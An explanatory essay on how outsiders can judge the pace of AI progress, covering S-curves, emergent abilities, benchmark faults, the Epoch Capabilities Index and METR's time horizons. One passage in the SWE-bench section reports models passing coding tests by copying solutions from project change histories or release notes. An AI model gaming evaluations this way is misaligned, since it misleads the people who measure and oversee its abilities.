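# Refinement or breakthrough: judging the pace of AI progress from public signals

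## What counts as refinement and what as breakthrough?

AI progress is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. No one can measure it directly. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new systems every few months. Outsiders have to judge the pace of progress from these releases, researchers' tests and what customers pay for, and careful people still reach opposite conclusions.

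Two reports published in November 2026 show how this happens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its main estimate, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully takes over its own improvement may be less than a year away. Five days after METR's report, a panel of twelve experts published the five-yearly report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel found that scaling (building AI with ever more computation and data) is running short of good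 new data and has become too expensive. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) told readers of The Next Web that scaling was nearing its limits.

METR's finding, reported on a Thursday, pointed to take-off, while the panel's, reported the following Tuesday, pointed to something close to stagnation. Both accounts cover the months since October 2025. Both may well be right, because METR was describing speed and the panel was describing a method, which can be near its end while performance climbs faster than before. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Judging any claim about the pace of AI therefore means asking both whether a new method has appeared and whether performance has left its earlier trend.

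Some disagreements remain even when both sides are talking about speed, because they differ over where to measure it. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The same day, Ramez Naam, who had made the sceptic's case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argued that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI can handle grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts and extrapolated test results had implied.

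### The basic vocabulary

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to adjust those numbers, and inference compute is the amount the finished model uses each time it answers. A company pays for training once per model and for inference with every question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The frontier is the best measured performance of any model available at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level.

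A reasoning model is a model trained with reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through a problem at length before it answers, which uses more inference compute per question. The first public example, OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024.

Better methods also let a company get more from the computing power it already has. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains this using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new technique reaches the same result with a third of the computation, the same machines provide three times as much effective compute.

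### New methods and old ones

Innovation researchers were debating this distinction long before language models existed. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the philosophy of science, meaning practitioners' shared outlook on which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. Dosi suggested that technologies also have paradigms, and that continuous improvement follows a trajectory within a paradigm while discontinuities come with a new one.

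Henderson and Clark argue in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) that dividing innovations into incremental and radical is too coarse. They classify a change by whether it keeps the core ideas behind a product's parts and whether it keeps the links between those parts. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical one because it brings in compressors, refrigerants and new technical disciplines. A portable fan falls between the two and is an architectural innovation, because its blade, motor and controls stay much the same but are arranged differently. Their fourth type, modular innovation, replaces the idea behind a part but keeps the arrangement, as when a digital telephone dial replaces an analog one. Modest novelty can have large effects. When rivals brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that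 needed little new science, Xerox took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share.

In AI, refinement means improving systems by tuning, enlarging and combining known methods. A breakthrough is a new method that makes possible something that known methods could not do in practice.

"Practical cost" is the most important part of that definition, as figures in the Epoch AI essay show. They compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it displaced. In experiments at 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training compute, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, it was 26 times as efficient. Extended to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the trend makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient, although the essay warns that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the extrapolation is even roughly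 right, no budget would have been large enough to reach modern performance with the older design. Yet somebody who saw only the smallest experiment would have found a sixfold saving and might reasonably have called it a refinement.

Henderson and Clark warn that their categories are matters of degree, and AI has many borderline cases. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run programs and try again. This is an architectural change, so it counts as a refinement under the definition above. Reasoning models are harder to place. Language models and reinforcement learning both existed well before 2024, so combining them looks architectural too. The choice of label depends mainly on whether enlarging the older kind of model would have done as well at an affordable price. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) provides one piece of evidence that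 it would not have. The paper fits growth curves to METR's measurements, and in that fit the gains from ordinary models stopped speeding up at about the time the first reasoning model arrived. Breakthrough is therefore the better label for reasoning models, though this is a judgement.

### Four combinations

The novelty of a method and the course of performance can vary independently, which gives four cases.

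| | Performance stays on trend | Performance leaves its trend |
|---|---|---|
| **New method** | Successive kinds of particle accelerator | Reasoning models, from September 2024 |
| **Known methods** | Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 (disputed) |

Particle accelerators are a classic case of new methods that merely keep a trend going. *Big and Small* (2010) recounts that from 1930 on, each type of machine raised the available energy exponentially until it reached its limit, and then another type took over. Across all types, the energy also grew exponentially, by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup> in 60 years, and physicists needed repeated breakthroughs to sustain that growth.

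In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after reasoning models arrived, though he adds that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller change.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is the opposite case. Programmers greeted it as a leap in December 2025, and Wiblin calls it "the key breakthrough" of the period. But he also says that nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles to progress, such as getting models to keep learning after training. The gains again came from more data, computation and reinforcement learning, and the index kept rising at the same pace as it had since 2024.

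The remaining case is performance that departs from its trend without a new method behind it. Wiblin places Claude Mythos Preview in this category. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model delivered about six months of progress in three. He attributes this to sheer size, but the only evidence of the model's size is a rumour that it has perhaps five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers) as the Opus models before it.

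Spending can also steepen a trend for good. Suppose performance rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. A company that triples its compute each year gains 4.8 points a year. If it starts multiplying its compute by ten each year instead, it gains 10 points a year, so its rate of progress roughly doubles without any new ideas. In the same way, progress slows when budgets stop growing.

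### How S-curves add up

A standard explanation for the accelerator pattern is that the performance of a single technology tends to follow an S-curve. It improves slowly while people learn to build the technology, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits.

In an invented example, a new method starts every three years and adds 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 points over its five years of useful life. In year four the first method adds 4 points and the second adds 2. In year five the first adds 2 and the second adds 4, and in year six the second adds 6 alone. From year three on, the total rises in a straight line, by 6 points a year, even though each method stops adding points after five years. If the third method, due in year seven, never arrives, the yearly gain drops to 4, then 2, then nothing.

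The futurist Ray Kurzweil built a general law on this pattern. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he held that individual technologies level off but their succession, a "cascade of S-curves", produces constant exponential growth, and he eventually read a purpose of the universe into it. S-curves can add up to exponential growth in this way, but Kurzweil assumed that a successor always arrives on time, and nothing in the arithmetic justifies that assumption.

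*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* applies the idea to AI with one S-curve for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. In the fit, the reasoning curve bends in the near future and then plateaus, unless there is another breakthrough of the same size. The fit matches the data better than METR's exponential, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and the paper says the comparison is not rigorous. Nine months later, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement. That counts somewhat against the forecast, though "near future" is vague.

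Ceilings are also hard to see in advance because engineers who expect a limit may stop trying to exceed it. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (1992) found that some firms got far more performance than others out of the same established components. It suggested that slow progress may be the result of a forecast that a technology is maturing, rather than the cause of one.

### Level jump, slope change and plateau

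Progress can depart from a trend in several ways. A level jump is a one-off rise above the trend line, after which the old slope resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, called an acceleration if the rate rises. A plateau is a lasting fall in that rate towards zero. In the invented scores below, the frontier gains 2 points a quarter until it departs from that trend in the fifth quarter.

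| Quarter | Old trend continues | Level jump | Slope change | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 108 | 110 | 110 | 107 |
| 6 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 107 |
| 7 | 112 | 114 | 118 | 107 |
| 8 | 114 | 116 | 122 | 107 |

In quarter five, the level jump and the slope change both give a score of 110, so they can't be told apart. Real scores also carry error. If each score could be off by 2 points either way, the two ranges overlap in quarter six (110 to 114 and 112 to 116), just touch in quarter seven, and separate only in quarter eight. The plateau also takes time to detect, because its score of 107 in quarter five is within the error of the 108 expected from the old trend.

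Mythos put observers in this position. In July 2026, Wiblin had only one later data point, Anthropic's next model two months after Mythos, and progress seemed to have returned to its old rate. He concluded that Mythos was probably a one-time jump, but said there was too little data to be sure. By November there were more data points, some from models Anthropic had not released. thezvi granted that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. With the internal models included, he thought the rate had changed.

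### What outsiders can see

Members of the public have test scores, releases, their own use of the products, revenue figures, company statements and news reports to go by.

A score is the closest we have to a direct measure of capability. It is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solved in a particular harness, which is the software around the model during a test, such as tools, memory and retries. A release date is less direct evidence because it shows when a company chose to offer a model, which may be months after the model gained the ability.

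People learn by using a product whether it is good enough for a given job, and their verdict can reverse while performance improves steadily. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he wrote of a powerful alien tool and an earthquake in his profession. Wiblin attributes the change to errors at each step of a long task becoming so rare that delegating a well-specified job was finally faster than doing it oneself. The public had made the opposite judgment about OpenAI's GPT-5 earlier that year, taking it for a flop even though it continued the existing trend.

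Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $47 billion in May 2026, and it is fair to infer that people find the models useful. But revenue also depends on prices, chip supply and how quickly firms adopt existing tools. The Stanford panel's statement that "AI is not yet paying its way" is about economic returns, which can stay poor while capability rises.

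On some points, outsiders have little evidence beyond what companies are willing to say. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. Even in METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

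News reports reflect what an editor judged worth printing, usually about one of the other signals. Since 2022, people have repeatedly predicted that AI is about to hit a wall, while measured performance kept rising. The Next Web's story with the headline about scaling also lists, a few paragraphs down, the methods the panel expects to come next.

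## What does a jump on one benchmark show?

A benchmark score can jump even when the underlying ability grows no faster than before. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its chance of solving a task follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that test designers commonly use to convert ability into a probability of success. If x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the tasks, the expected score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). A model that starts at x = −2 scores as follows.

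| Year | x | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Ability rises by one unit every year, but an observer in year three, who has seen the yearly gain in score grow from 15 points to 23, may well report an acceleration. By year seven the gain is down to 3 points, and the same observer may report that progress has stalled. The rise in the middle years is steeper if the tasks are about equally hard, because models start to solve them at nearly the same time, and gentler if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

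Long tasks produce jumps in another way. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks, because 0.9<sup>20</sup> is about 0.12. At 98% per step it finishes 67%, so an 8-point gain in reliability per step raises the score by 55 points. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, a 2026 mathematical paper, proves more generally that the more parts of an answer have to be right at once, the more steeply the score can rise for the same small gain on each part.

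The jump in the 20-step example is real, though. Going from 90% to 98% means one slip in 50 steps instead of one in 10, so someone who needs the whole job done is much better off.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, mostly by plotting scores against model size or training compute instead of time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases from several model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The score of Google's LaMDA did the same at about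 10<sup>23</sup>.

In one of their cases, refinement brought progress that had seemed to require a breakthrough. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, which was much larger but had broadly the same design as GPT-3, later beat chance.

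The best-known reply came a year later from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that researchers create most of these jumps by their choice of metric. In their model, the chance of getting one token (a word or piece of a word) right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, as p = exp(−(N/c)<sup>α</sup>), where c is positive and α negative. If an answer needs L correct tokens, the share of fully correct answers is roughly p<sup>L</sup>, which can stay near zero for a long time as N grows and then rise sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, roughly L(1 − p), falls smoothly. They added that a small test can miss weak models' successes. A model that solves 1.2% of tasks will score zero on a 50-task test more often than not.

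The apparent jump in three-digit addition, for example, came from the scoring rule and from the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracies per digit are about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit then rises by about 19 points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 between the last two.

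Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account in three settings. They re-scored GPT-3's multiplication and addition by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps became smooth improvements. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When they re-scored LaMDA's answers by the probability it had assigned to each option, its jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

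Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual gains. They had also found that the probability of the right answer rose in small models even though their scores had not yet improved. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

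Critics have since found weak points in the reply. Berti and colleagues doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also argue that the numerical threshold for calling a result emergent was too high, since successive scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall far short of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more practical objection that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program runs, and that researchers may choose the smooth metric only after seeing the jump.

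The stronger counterevidence is that some jumps also appear under a smooth metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Performance rose sharply once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, whether they measured accuracy or the probability given to the correct answer.

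Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggested that chance differences between training runs can produce jumps, an explanation that partly supports both camps. They trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers from which training started, yet at many sizes they fell into two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The researchers found a similar split on a multiple-choice benchmark after retraining parts of a small language model 80 times, and it remained under a continuous metric. Since developers rarely train a large model more than once at each size, a published curve may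 jump because one run landed in the lower cluster and the next in the upper. Whether this holds for frontier models is unknown, as the language models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of publicly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. They found that none of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

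That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. But who is right about any given skill matters less for judging the pace of AI than one might expect, because skills that appear abruptly at different times can add up to a steady trend, just as the S-curves of successive methods can.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 from launch to saturation

The history of FrontierMath shows these effects in practice. The benchmark is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, most of them private, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. At its launch in July 2025, Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve. Two were public samples, so Epoch scored models on the other 48.

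| When | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

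Early records on FrontierMath Tier 4 meant little. GPT-5 Pro beat the previous leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, by one problem out of 48, or about 2 percentage points. Epoch noted in *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* that the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-5.4 Pro's score also raised the worry that answers had leaked into training, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* therefore reports the two groups separately. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, a difference that Epoch did not consider significant. If answers had leaked, we would expect a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see, so the result is reassuring, but there are too few problems to detect a small leak.

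Epoch AI then revised the test on June 12, 2026, correcting 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removing 7, which left 43, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of those are public, as systems-analysis.ru notes, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the other 41.

The scores before and after June are not strictly comparable, but a worst case limits how much the repair could have mattered. If all 19 faulty problems had caused Epoch to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original 50. The models at launch, which solved two or three problems, would still have solved less than 10% of the sound ones. The repair could therefore explain much of the gap between 62% and 97.6%, but not the rise from 5%, so models became far better at this kind of mathematics in fourteen months.

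It is much harder to tell whether they improved at a rising speed. Converting the four scores to ability with the inverse of the logistic curve gives steps of 1.0, 1.4 and 4.2 units, so the last step appears to be by far the largest. But the problem set changed between the last two scores, and near the top of the scale a small difference in score makes a large difference in estimated ability. If Astra had missed one more problem, its score would have been 95% and the last step would have been 0.7 units smaller.

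Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Saturation can hide real differences. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of one another on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, while their scores on a reasoning test spanned 9.1 points.

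Even after models saturate a benchmark, they may still fail on other problems in the same subject. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra scored 3%.

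### Broken tasks, leaked answers and chosen numbers

Errors like those in FrontierMath are common. In SWE-bench, models try to repair real faults in open-source software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a plateau.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions the task never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions,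 so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

These percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so this unnoticed ceiling caused at least some of the apparent slowdown. A model can score higher only by guessing or remembering what the tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes.

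Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. OpenAI looked for it by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's model reproduced one solution when given only the task's ID. Such recall can raise scores without any gain in programming ability.

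OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a second audit, in which a largely automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests, which accept incomplete repairs, explain some of these passes, and copying explains some too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it caught models taking solutions from the projects' change histories.

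OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these benchmarks because it competes on them, but an outsider reached a similar result. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that, in a check of the whole set, 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

A score can also rise because a developer has trained a model for that kind of test, even if no test items leaked into the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks in which a model works through typed commands. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 items from the benchmarks they used for evaluation, looking for copied passages and close paraphrases. This check is good practice and guards against memorised answers. A model trained this way may really get better at command-line work, but a higher score on these benchmarks would not show that it had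 improved equally at everything else.

Companies also choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's own FrontierMath results for earlier models differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation per question or a different selection of problems.

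A company that announces only its largest benchmark gain can report an improvement that is due to chance without saying anything false. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and random error moves the difference between their scores by about 3 points (one standard deviation) on each of ten benchmarks. The new model's largest gain across the ten will average 4.6 points.

### When one score is strong evidence

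A jump deserves more weight if the tasks are new. Nobody can have trained a model on the solution to an open Erdős problem, so that benchmark is unusually safe from leaks until people publish solutions. But scores on it start near zero, where the logistic curve is flat. If Astra's successor were a full unit better, the score would rise only from 3% to about 8%, or from two problems to five.

The harness, like the budget, has to stay the same, or the comparison mixes the effect of the model with that of the software around it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model with the same set-up. This removes one source of misleading score changes, but the benchmark's broken tasks still affect every run. Independent testers also help because they have less to gain from choosing flattering settings. Independence is a matter of degree, as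 OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows, and withholding problems from the developer is a useful safeguard.

Scoring the same answers in more than one way also helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric or prompt changes and whether it appears within separate groups of tasks. If the jump becomes a steady climb when answers can earn partial credit, the new ability may still be useful, but the jump is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

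Gains on unrelated tests are the most informative, because leaks, faulty tasks and targeted practice mostly affect one benchmark or one kind of work. Some subjects are also better guides than others. In Sun and Wang's analysis, scores on tests of broad reasoning and knowledge moved most closely with scores on the other tests, while mathematics scores were more independent. A model that improves sharply only on FrontierMath may have had a lot of mathematical training. If it also improves on newly written coding tasks and on legal questions, general improvement is the more likely explanation.

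## How are long-run measures of AI capability built?

Most benchmarks can distinguish between models for only a year or two before they saturate. To track progress for longer, researchers have to put the results of many tests on one scale. The two most cited scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures ability in points derived from benchmark scores, and METR's time horizon, which measures it in human working time.

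### Joining benchmarks into one index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give each model a single number for its ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same logistic function that converts ability into a score on a single benchmark.

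A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The more alike the tasks are in difficulty, the higher the slope.

Researchers can observe only the scores and must infer the other numbers from them. They can compare benchmarks of different ages because some models have been tested on more than one. In this invented example, all slopes are 1 and test X has a difficulty of 0.

| | Test X (old) | Test Y | Test Z (new) |
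|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | – |
| Model B | – | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | – | 73% |

On the logistic curve, a score of 73% means the model's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below. Model A therefore has an ability of 1, which puts the difficulty of test Y at 2. That gives model B an ability of 3, test Z a difficulty of 4 and model C an ability of 5. Model C is four units ahead of model A, even though they never took the same test.

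Errors pass along the same chain. If model A had scored 22% on test Y instead of 27%, test Y would be rated about 0.3 units harder, and the ability estimates for models B and C would both rise by 0.3 even though their answers hadn't changed. More overlap between tests reduces this risk. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and they excluded models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

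The equation does not fix a zero or a unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

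Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with nearly every score. In its data of September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points (159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-4, from March 2023, has 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1). The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the interval for Fable 5 is as wide as five and a half months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks before Fable 5, has 161.7 points, which is too close to tell which model is better. Fable 5 is clearly ahead of GPT-5, which was released ten months before it.

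The newest and hardest benchmarks add limited information. Few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Some scores also come from outside sources that tested different models with different harnesses.

Giving each model a single score is also a simplification. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks can therefore raise or lower a company's position, and an index with many coding tests will favour a company that concentrates on code.

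### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, instead of by how models score on it. A model's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. When the paper was published, the time horizon of frontier models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

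Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that very different tests can be put on a common scale by how long they take a person. METR combined three collections of tasks. The shortest are 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench adds AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

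To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.

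Each model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which a note on its modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. At 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

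Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the slope matters. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted. Putting both values into the formula gives (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup> = 27/289, so β is about 0.58, which together with the 50% horizon determines the whole curve.

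| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

This curve is very flat, so tasks have to become about 115 times as long for predicted success to fall from 80% to 20%. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes for the same 50% horizon. The bottom row is extrapolated, since even METR's later and larger suite had no task over 30 hours.

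METR attributes much of the flatness to failures on easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and because a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, the fitted curve is flatter. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

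The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability. The 80% figure is a better starting point for anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them affects the level far more than the pace. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but a few flawed tasks could change that figure completely.

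A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

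The human times are also open to criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the group of people METR timed very small and biased. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day. But if every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The error would distort the trend only if it were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones.

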